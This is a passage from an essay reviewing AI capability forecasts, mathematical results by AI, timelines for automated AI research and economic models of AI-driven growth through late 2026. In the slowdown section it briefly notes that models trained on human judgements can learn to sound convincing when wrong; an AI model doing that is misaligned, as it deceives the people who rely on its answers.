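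Yet the time horizon grew faster in 2025 than before. It had historically doubled about every 210 days, but it doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Over a year, a doubling time of 210 days multiplies the length of task by 3.3, and one of 135 days multiplies it by 6.5. People who compared GPT-5 with their hopes for it saw a slowdown while this measure was speeding up.

Models released after GPT-5 stayed on the fast trend. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead shortened their assumed doubling time in April from about five and a half months to between four and four and a half, close to the 2025 rate. They did so partly because of the new models' results and partly because METR had revised its measure. Critics of the measure include Marcus, who thinks it is a bad basis for predictions, and even the forecasters who rely on it admit large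 weaknesses. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say it is unclear what time horizon, if any, would amount to automating a programmer's job. But a capability plateau should have lengthened the doubling time, and it did not.

### How forecasters scored on AI progress

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them subject experts and others superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers fixed the questions in advance, so hindsight could not affect which predictions they scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers.

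The table shows the probability each group assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved. MATH is a set of competition problems for school students, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters, percent | Domain experts, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1 | 43.5 |
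| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four occurring would have been one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about one in 500 by the experts'. But underestimating language models could have caused all four misses, so they are closer to a single large mistake, which the experts also made to a lesser degree.

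The olympiad result was hard to dismiss as an artifact of how the model was tested. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI as saying that the model worked through two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI said it had used only general-purpose techniques, with no system built for the olympiad.

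The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Their underestimation of progress was particular to AI, which suggests that many of them misunderstood how quickly scaling was working.

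Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, even when their forecasts were combined. Many questions were easy to predict with this rule because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so its success is weak evidence that any particular AI trend will last.

Domain experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but that doesn't show that their long-range views are right. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views of long-term risks. The groups disagreed more sharply about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and domain experts gave it 9 percent.

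### Open mathematical problems in 2026

Mathematics shows most clearly how capabilities have changed, because a proof is either correct or not. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that high-school problems were still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, AI systems could solve problems that experts had designed so that only the best human specialists could solve them.

Judgements of AI's mathematical ability went out of date within months. After a team of mathematicians tested models on research problems in mid-2026, Howlett's *AI Gets a C on Its Hardest Math Test Yet* described the models as useful but deeply flawed assistants. Yet in May an internal OpenAI model had already disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. The Algorithmic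 Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports announcements in late July that two more conjectures were false, one of them 153 years old. On August 1 OpenAI published solutions to, or large advances on, ten open problems. Finding them would have cost about $2,000 in computing at the company's usual prices, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

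In October OpenAI released results on 372 of roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of these results were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. It estimates the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. The model made no publishable progress on about nine-tenths of the problems, but hardly any professional mathematician could have settled even a few of them in the same time.

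In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the proof within a day and that several independent programs confirmed it was valid. On the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the Riemann proof overshadowed this result.

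*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI got most of its October results from a single prompt each, while Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts at the Riemann proof. That proof therefore shows what an expert and an AI system can do together, but it is weaker evidence of what the system could have done alone.

Counting solved problems can mislead if most of them are obscure. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing problems posed by Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of those years earlier. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder accounted for obscurity by ranking problems on how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months.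 That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, so the recent pace is about 70 times as fast. At that pace, the remaining 68 problems on the list would be solved in about 13 months. The number of famous problems solved each year will eventually fall even if AI keeps improving, and somebody may mistake the fall for a plateau.

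The evidence is against the objection that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which are single cases that disprove a general claim and that a fast computer might find by searching. Counterexamples made up 21 percent of OpenAI's October results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they made up about a fifth of AI's solutions and a quarter of the solutions people had found over the previous decade.

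In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, sceptical computer scientists said they would take fears about AI seriously if it solved Millennium Problems, a list that includes Riemann and Navier–Stokes. He complains that people now set a new test each time AI passes the old one. A sceptic may have good reasons for wanting a harder test, but the earlier forecast was still wrong.

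### Forecasts of automated AI research

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves very quickly. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median dates were later. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers was late 2029. In April he moved it to mid-2028, and by August it had changed little.

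Then METR spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

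They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define it as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The forecast's simpler methods extend recent trends and mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One of them gives the end of 2027 even though it assumes that research continues at its current pace with no further help from automation, so the forecast does not depend entirely on AI improving itself faster and faster.

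But it depends heavily on one uncertain estimate for one company. If Anthropic is progressing only 1.3 times as fast as before, AI's share of the speed-up comes to a factor of about 1.2, and most of the surprise disappears. Lifland and colleagues also wrote quickly and could not settle why their earlier model had been wrong. They are in the position of a productivity forecaster who revises the trend sharply after a single year. If the break is real, they have recognised it early, but they may be reacting to noise.

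The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind at about the same time. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He was persuaded by AI's progress on problems with checkable answers and by its implications for AI research, where an experiment can often show whether a new training method works.

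Patel had argued for a year and a half that models lacked basic learning abilities, which made them less useful at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) keeps that view and still thinks it naive to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could do all white-collar work. But he has changed his mind about how soon automated research could supply the missing abilities.

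### The case for a slowdown

Anyone predicting a plateau in late 2026 has to explain why progress would stop soon after its fastest year. The best explanations concern limits on what developers can keep adding.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human writing was about 300 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, and that developers would probably use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can replace some of it with model-generated text. This works best for mathematics and programming, where a program can filter out mistakes, and less well for subjects where it is hard to tell good text from bad.

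Electricity is harder to replace. Suppose a training run needs 100 megawatts, developers use four times as much computation each year, and chips become 40 percent more efficient each year. The power needed then grows about 2.9-fold a year. After three years a run needs 2.3 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. After five it needs about 19 gigawatts, or around 4 percent of average American electricity use. Companies can spread the work over several sites or let a run take longer, but they cannot keep nearly tripling the power every year for long.

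Money could run out first. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel expect total AI investment to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade, about a third of one year's American output. They discuss whether borrowing to fund this investment could raise interest rates enough to push some countries into a debt crisis. Lenders might also lose patience if revenue grows more slowly than the debts.

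The scaling formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of such limits. When computing power grows fourfold in a year, loss falls by about 6.7 percent. If growth slows to 50 percent a year, loss falls by only 2 percent, so the yearly gain from pretraining shrinks by more than two-thirds but does not stop. Better methods could make up the difference, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, and AI may now be helping them find more. The limits make a slowdown in scaling very likely at some point, but progress in capabilities may or may not slow with it.

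Another weakness is that the most impressive gains have come where a program can check the answer. Strategy, management and choosing research questions have no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. Developers can train a model on human judgements of its answers, but people are slow and inconsistent, and the model can learn to sound convincing when it is wrong. If skills learned on checkable problems do not transfer to other work, AI could become superhuman at proofs but remain mediocre at many other tasks.

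In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) says AI can often do math work in minutes that used to take hours, but estimates that it raises productivity by only about 50 percent. At that rate, the same work still takes two-thirds as long as before. Some of that time goes to understanding the results, which people still have to do.

Counts of discoveries may also exaggerate their value. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that lists of known software security flaws had grown much faster than lists of the flaws that attackers actually exploit. In some areas of mathematics, submissions had doubled in less than a year, but METR thought the value of AI's contributions was difficult to measure. METR wrote this in August, before the largest results, and the Riemann hypothesis is a major problem, but the doubt remains reasonable for ordinary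 papers.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress than most forecasters in this debate do, gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that when the two debated in November, they agreed that the difference was not huge and that either probability was high enough to need a serious plan.

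Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which leaves plenty of time for shortages of power or money to matter. But he forecasts a longer timeline, without a halt in progress. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

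## The reasoning behind forecasts of a small economic effect from AI

People who agree about what AI will be able to do can still expect very different economic growth. The economist Cunningham (2025) collected forecasts of how much AI will add to growth in the decade to 2035. Most of the economists expect between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecasts 0.15 points, the OECD 0.4 to 1.3, and the bank Goldman Sachs just under 1.5. Many people who work in AI expect between 3 and 30 points. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) mentions Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote of 30 percent or more.

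An extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would leave output 1 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise be, and an extra 1.5 points would leave it 16 percent higher. At 30 percent growth a year, output would increase almost fourteenfold. Part of the gap arises because most economists forecast average growth over ten years, while Amodei and Aschenbrenner describe how fast growth could become. But most of the disagreement is real. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, perhaps because they start from different beliefs about the world and not only about AI.

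### Acemoglu's calculation

The low end of the range comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who won a Nobel prize in economics that year. If a task accounts for 1 percent of the economy's costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1 percent more with the same workers and equipment. Adding up these savings over every task that AI improves gives the gain in total factor productivity (TFP):

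TFP gain ≈ share of tasks affected × share of those worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the numbers Acemoglu used:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

The forecast gain is 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that would be worth roughly $200 billion a year by the tenth year, a large sum that would hardly show in the growth figures.

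The 20 percent comes from a 2023 study that rated thousands of work tasks by whether a language model could greatly shorten them. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated how many visual tasks firms could automate for less than they paid people to do them. The 27 percent is the average of the results of two experiments. In one, an AI assistant made customer-support workers 14 percent more productive, and in the other, ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on short pieces of writing by 40 percent. The last number accounts for the buildings and equipment a task uses, which AI does not make cheaper.

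Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to about 0.55 percent. Both experiments used tasks where it is fairly easy to tell a good result from a bad one, and he expected AI to save less on tasks where this is harder.

Also in 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain ten times as large.

| Input, percent | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
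|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 20 | 60 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23 | 50 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27 | 40 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5 | 57 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 | 6.8 |

The two estimates differ in all three inputs, and the formula multiplies the differences together. Aghion and Bunel's first input is 3 times Acemoglu's, their second 2.2 times and their third 1.5 times. Inputs that sound moderate also give a much larger result than Acemoglu's. If AI affects half of all tasks, firms automate half of those, and automation cuts the total cost of each by 30 percent, the gain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 7.5 percent. If the 30 percent applies only to labour costs, the gain is 4 percent, still six times Acemoglu's figure.

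Aghion has since given a higher estimate. Sina's *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点* (2026) reports that he told a conference in September that AI could add about 1.08 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. That is close to the 1.1 points that information technology added in the United States in the late 1990s.

### Which of the inputs have aged

The 23 percent has become the least reliable of the figures because it was estimated for computer vision, on the assumption that a firm would have to pay for a system suited to each task. The same language model can work on many tasks, so the fixed cost of automating one more is much lower.

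The 20 percent figure is also out of date, because the ratings described models from early 2023, which were much worse than current systems at jobs with many steps. The share should now be higher, but perhaps not several times higher, because much of the economy's work is physical and language models have changed that work far less.

Acemoglu's figure of 27 percent may have held up better than the other two. Most people still work alongside AI, and even in mathematics, where AI is unusually strong, dynomight's estimate amounts to a saving of one third of the time, which isn't far from 27 percent. Savings can be far larger when a system does an entire job alone.

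*Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks and output rising by 1 to 1.5 percent. His original 2024 forecast ran to 2034, while this one runs to 2036. If the forecast were renewed every year, its end date would keep moving and it could never be checked, so the 2024 version, with its end date fixed at 2034, is the one to judge.

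Acemoglu gave his reasons in a July essay, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). He thinks AI is far from reliable enough to take over whole jobs, and that organisations will need many changes before they can use it well. His example is the speech-recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997. But consumers gained almost nothing from it for the next twenty years because of corporate takeovers, badly chosen markets and compatibility problems.

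The example shows that a working technology can go unused for a long time, but AI is spreading much faster than that program did. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly, though most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and its effect on national productivity seems small so far.

### What the calculation leaves out

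Acemoglu's formula doesn't produce fast growth even with very generous inputs. If AI affected 60 percent of tasks, firms automated 70 percent of those, and labour costs on the automated tasks fell by 70 percent, total factor productivity would rise by about 16 percent in ten years, or about 1.5 percent a year. The formula measures a one-off gain from doing today's work more cheaply, so it can't represent growth that keeps accelerating.

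In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use older inventions to explain the difference. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo and the microscope had longer effects, because people kept inventing new uses for electric power and scientists used the microscope to make further discoveries. In Acemoglu's formula, AI is like the light bulb and raises productivity growth only until everyone has adopted it.

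He knows about the omission. In Lichtenberg's interview, he said that AI could do much more for the economy if it let workers do things they could not do before, and he gave the example of podcasts, which greatly increased the demand for news. In 2024 he set aside faster scientific research because he expected it to have little economic effect within ten years. That expectation was easier to defend before AI began solving famous open problems in mathematics. Still, a theorem usually takes a long time to affect economic output, so the omission might not matter much by 2034.

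### How bottlenecks limit the gain

Bottlenecks are another reason to expect a small effect. A hospital with free paperwork still needs nurses, and it can't use a million forms in place of one nurse. Economists describe how easily one task can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set it at 0.5. With that value, if AI affects a fifth of the economy's tasks, output relative to today is

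output = 1 ÷ (0.2 ÷ a + 0.8 ÷ b)

where a is the amount of work done on that fifth and b is the amount done on everything else, both compared with today.

When a and b are 1, output is 1. If AI makes the first fifth of tasks free, firms can do unlimited amounts of them, and 0.2 ÷ a falls to zero. Output is then 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, a gain of only 25 percent. Doing ten times as much of those tasks would already raise output by 22 percent, so perfecting the technology after that would add only about 3 percentage points.

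But the people who used to do the automated tasks can work on the others. If they all move and are equally good at their new work, b rises to 1.25 and total output rises by 56 percent. The table repeats the calculation for larger shares.

| Share of tasks that AI makes free, percent | Output as a multiple of today's, if the freed workers do nothing | The same, if they move to the remaining tasks |
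|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 50 | 2 | 4 |
| 80 | 5 | 25 |
| 95 | 20 | 400 |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so bottlenecks limit growth as long as a sizeable share of work cannot be automated, but much less after that. Automated tasks would still cost money, because AI needs chips and electricity, so the larger multiples are upper limits.

Acemoglu's forecast is low mainly because he expects firms to automate so few tasks. Bottlenecks alone cannot justify a forecast that low, since a gain of 25 percent spread over ten years is 2.3 percentage points a year, more than most of the economists in Cunningham's collection expect.

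Korinek and colleagues note that estimates of the elasticity range from below 1 to above 1. If it were exactly 1, a tenfold increase in a fifth of tasks would raise output by 58 percent instead of 22 percent, and further increases in those tasks could raise output without limit.

### Rapid progress with growth of 4 to 5 percent

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept much of what AI insiders say about the technology, and think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun and will continue. But they consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. That is small compared with the insiders' numbers, but it would still more than double the current American growth rate of about 2 percent.

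Moll and Imas suggest deciding first how much richer a country will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another fifteen years at that rate would make the country a hundred times as rich as it is now. The exercise is a good check on growth rates that people suggest casually. But anyone's sense of a plausible income comes from living in an economy that grows by about 2 percent a year, and the dispute is about whether that will continue.

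Forecasters who expect a small effect argue that double-digit growth requires several conditions to hold at the same time. AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy, and people have to keep spending heavily on what it automates instead of turning to human services or scarce physical goods. The extra output needs buyers, and firms have to be willing to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the economy's value, and automated research has to make technology advance explosively.

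The five conditions are linked, because AI good enough to automate research would probably automate a lot of other work soon afterwards. If each condition has a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is therefore higher than the 17 percent it would be if they were independent. Continued spending looks like the hardest condition to satisfy, because people usually spend a smaller share of their income on things that become very cheap.

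The two economists have also bet that American output per head will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would still win if it grew by 12 percent a year, even though their baseline would then be badly wrong.

### The cost of checking AI's work

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) expects AI to raise productivity less than computers did around 2000. Computers made calculation and search faster, and people could generally trust a spreadsheet's arithmetic. A language model writes a report itself, and its errors can look plausible, so someone who knows the subject has to check it, a burden Frey calls the verification tax.

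Suppose a lawyer needs two hours to write a memo. If AI drafts it in 5 minutes and the lawyer needs 40 minutes to check it, the lawyer can produce 2.7 times as many memos. If checking takes 115 minutes, AI saves nothing.

Frey cites the customer-support experiment that Acemoglu used, in which results were easy to judge and productivity rose by 14 percent. He contrasts it with a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their own projects when they could use AI, partly because they spent time reviewing and correcting its work. That trial used tools from early 2025, which were far less capable than current systems, so it is weak evidence about the next ten years.

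He also describes a leading New York law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, that filed a court motion containing citations AI had invented. A program can easily check whether a case exists, so the example suggests that some of the verification tax will disappear once firms automate the easy checks. The argument is much more convincing for a medical diagnosis or a business strategy, where nobody can quickly tell whether the answer is right and a person has to take responsibility for it. Frey adds that firms may hire fewer junior staff because AI does their work, and later find that they have too few experts to check it.

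TechNews' *諾貝爾獎經濟學家潑冷水* (2026) reports that Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel prize winner at the London School of Economics, thinks AI is unlikely to return Western economies to their old era of high productivity growth and sees hardly any evidence of gains so far. The lack of visible gains is weak evidence for his forecast, just as a similar lack was weak evidence for pessimism about computers in 1987.

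### Whether anyone will want the extra output

The economist Diane Coyle argues in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that growth comes from solving problems people still have, so a technology stops driving growth once it has fully solved one. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth, they had to work less than half a second, so light had become more than 20,000 times cheaper. Electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of British output, and printing is 0.5 percent. She expects AI's share of output to shrink in the same way, and the value of human relationships to rise.

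Coyle is probably right that AI will end up as a small share of output, but it could still contribute a lot to growth. Electricity is a small industry because it became cheap, and it raised productivity in nearly every other industry. Her argument doesn't establish how much growth AI will bring during the decades when it is getting cheaper, so it doesn't conflict with a forecast of 4 or 5 percent.

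A working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, examines a different limit, consumer demand. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that automation on a very large scale would raise the share of output that goes into investment and reduce the share that consumers buy. The companies developing AI might then earn too little from consumers to justify further innovation.

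Suppose consumers buy 80 of every 100 dollars of output, and automation reduces that to 50. Output then has to grow by 60 percent before the consumer market is as large as it was. That takes 24 years at 2 percent annual growth and five years at 10 percent. The shortage would therefore slow an economy most when growth was already slow, and might be fairly brief in a boom. Hansen had the opposite fear in 1938, that firms would invest too little.

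In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas discusses an older version of the worry, the writer Martin Ford's argument that mass production must decline once machines take most jobs, because workers are also the customers. But the wages that workers lose become somebody else's income. If the owners of AI spend or invest that income, total demand holds up. Demand falls if they try to save more than firms want to invest, which is secular stagnation again, and governments have ways to respond to that.

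### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues wrote their scenarios for the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude. They describe three paths for the American economy up to 2030 and assign them no probabilities. The growth rates in the last row are the ones Coyle gives.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects, percent | 20 | 30 | 50 |
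| Share of the work on those that it actually does, percent | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| TFP gain by 2030, percent | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| Output in 2030 compared with no AI, percent higher | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32 |
| Growth in 2030, percent a year | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that AI does 4 percent of the economy's work in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. Output rises by more than TFP because machines take over work from people, and firms then invest in more machines.

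The modest scenario forecasts only slightly more output than Acemoglu does, though over six years instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, nearly a fifth of workers in office and professional jobs are unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. The model leaves out the possibility that lost wages would weaken demand, so it might overstate output in that scenario.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do and put the median answers into the model. The result was close to the substantial scenario, so the public seems to expect more growth from AI than most economists do.

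The scenarios have no probabilities, so the economy's path to 2030 cannot prove them wrong. But they show that one method can produce widely different forecasts, and that the extreme scenario requires AI to do seven or eight times as much of the economy's work as the modest one.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) concluded that AI could plausibly speed up economic growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did, if it could replace human labour broadly. They examined nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and found that none decisively ruled this out.

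Their argument depends on the fact that an economy can build machines but not people. When a country doubles its factories without doubling its workforce, output less than doubles. If AI can do the work, the country can double its labor as well as its factories, and output can double too.

Suppose the country reinvests 30 percent of its output, its capital is worth three years' output, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. Investment then adds 10 percent to the capital each year and wear removes 5 percent, so capital grows by 5 percent a year. Output grows at the same rate because nothing else is scarce. If unlimited machine labour also lets the same factories run day and night and produce twice as much, capital is worth only a year and a half of output. Investment then adds 20 percent a year, and growth after wear is 15 percent. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 analysis,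 also assumes free labour and argues that growth would depend only on how quickly factories, machines and infrastructure could produce more of themselves.

Automated research could make growth keep accelerating. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones analysed AI that produces new ideas as well as goods, and asked under what conditions growth might become unlimited. Ideas get harder to find, and an estimate used by Korinek and colleagues implies that doubling research improves technology by about 27 percent in the long run. But if AI does all the work, doubling the economy's machines doubles both its output and its research budget, and the new ideas then raise output by another 27 percent, to about 2.5 times its original level. Because output more than doubles each time the machines double, each doubling of the machines comes sooner than the last.

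After reviewing many such models, Trammell and Korinek describe the first effect as capital that replicates itself and the second as capital that improves itself. They conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably have both effects. Models differ greatly in how much automation rapid growth requires. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in one of its models, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, but growth above 30 percent a year requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

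The most serious reply is that research has bottlenecks too. A chemist still has to run experiments, and a drug company has to wait while patients take part in trials. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI raises research effort by about a third, but by 2030 the country's stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been, because discoveries accumulate slowly. The gain would eventually reach about 10 percent. Korinek and colleagues say their model omits some ways in which automation and research reinforce each other, so they regard this as a lower bound. In another 2026 paper that Korinek co-wrote, automated research does lead to explosive growth.

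Jones and Tonetti take this reply furthest, by allowing AI to automate research as well as production and finding that the remaining tasks still limit growth. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that their results put output 4 percent higher by 2040, with explosive growth perhaps detectable some time after 2100. They based the pace of future automation on its past pace, in the whole business sector for one version and in the faster-moving computer sector for another.

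This is a careful way to choose a number, but it assumes much of the answer. Past machines could each do only a narrow range of things, while a single AI model can already work in dozens of occupations. If AI took over most office work in ten years instead of fifty, the same kind of model would give much faster growth. The bottleneck argument still holds for physical work, including the physical part of research. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* describes estimates by Imas and co-authors that if AI did all the non-physical work in science, output would double in some fields and rise fifteenfold in computer science and statistics. If the work left for people sets the pace, these estimates imply that about half of the work is physical in the fields where output doubles, and about 7 percent in computer science and statistics.

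Charles Jones, who helped write several of these papers, expects an outcome between the extremes. He argues in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026) that bottlenecks will slow AI's effect without removing it. American output per head has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and he thinks the rate could pass 5 percent once machines have taken over nearly all remaining tasks, a process he expects to take decades. He finished the article before Anthropic approached him about a job, and has been employed there since the end of June.

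His timing depends a lot on robots, because so many of the remaining tasks are physical. Anthropic's scenarios assume no rapid progress in robotics, and Korinek and colleagues stopped at 2030 largely for that reason.

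## What output, productivity and jobs data show by late 2026

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). That is more than three times the 2010s average, but it covers only three months. The rate was 2.1 percent in the second quarter and, according to Fleming's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears*, 0.8 percent in the first. Over the year to September, output per hour rose 2.4 percent, almost the same as the 2.5 percent Fleming gives for the year to December 2025. Productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but growth did not clearly speed up during 2026.

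Recent figures also change a lot after publication. In November, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported the first official estimate of productivity growth for the quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) later reported that growth in total output had been revised from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, and the productivity estimate then rose from 3.6 to 4.9 percent. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had lowered its estimates of the hours Americans worked in 2024 and 2025 while leaving output unchanged, which helped raise average productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year.

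### Why output per hour and technical progress disagree

Output per hour can rise without better technology, so the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) removes the effects of extra capital, better-qualified workers and utilisation (how hard firms work their staff and equipment). The remainder is called adjusted TFP. The breakdown below covers the business sector and averages the four quarters to June 2026.

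| Source of growth in output per hour | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Harder use of staff and equipment | 1.5 |
| More capital per hour and better-qualified workers | 0.9 |
| Adjusted TFP | −0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The negative figure probably does not mean that technology got worse. The bank has to estimate utilisation because nobody can observe it directly, and one year's estimate is rough. Since the bank made this calculation, the Commerce Department has raised its figure for second-quarter output growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. If nothing else changed, the revision would raise the year's adjusted TFP growth by about 0.2 percentage points, to slightly below zero.

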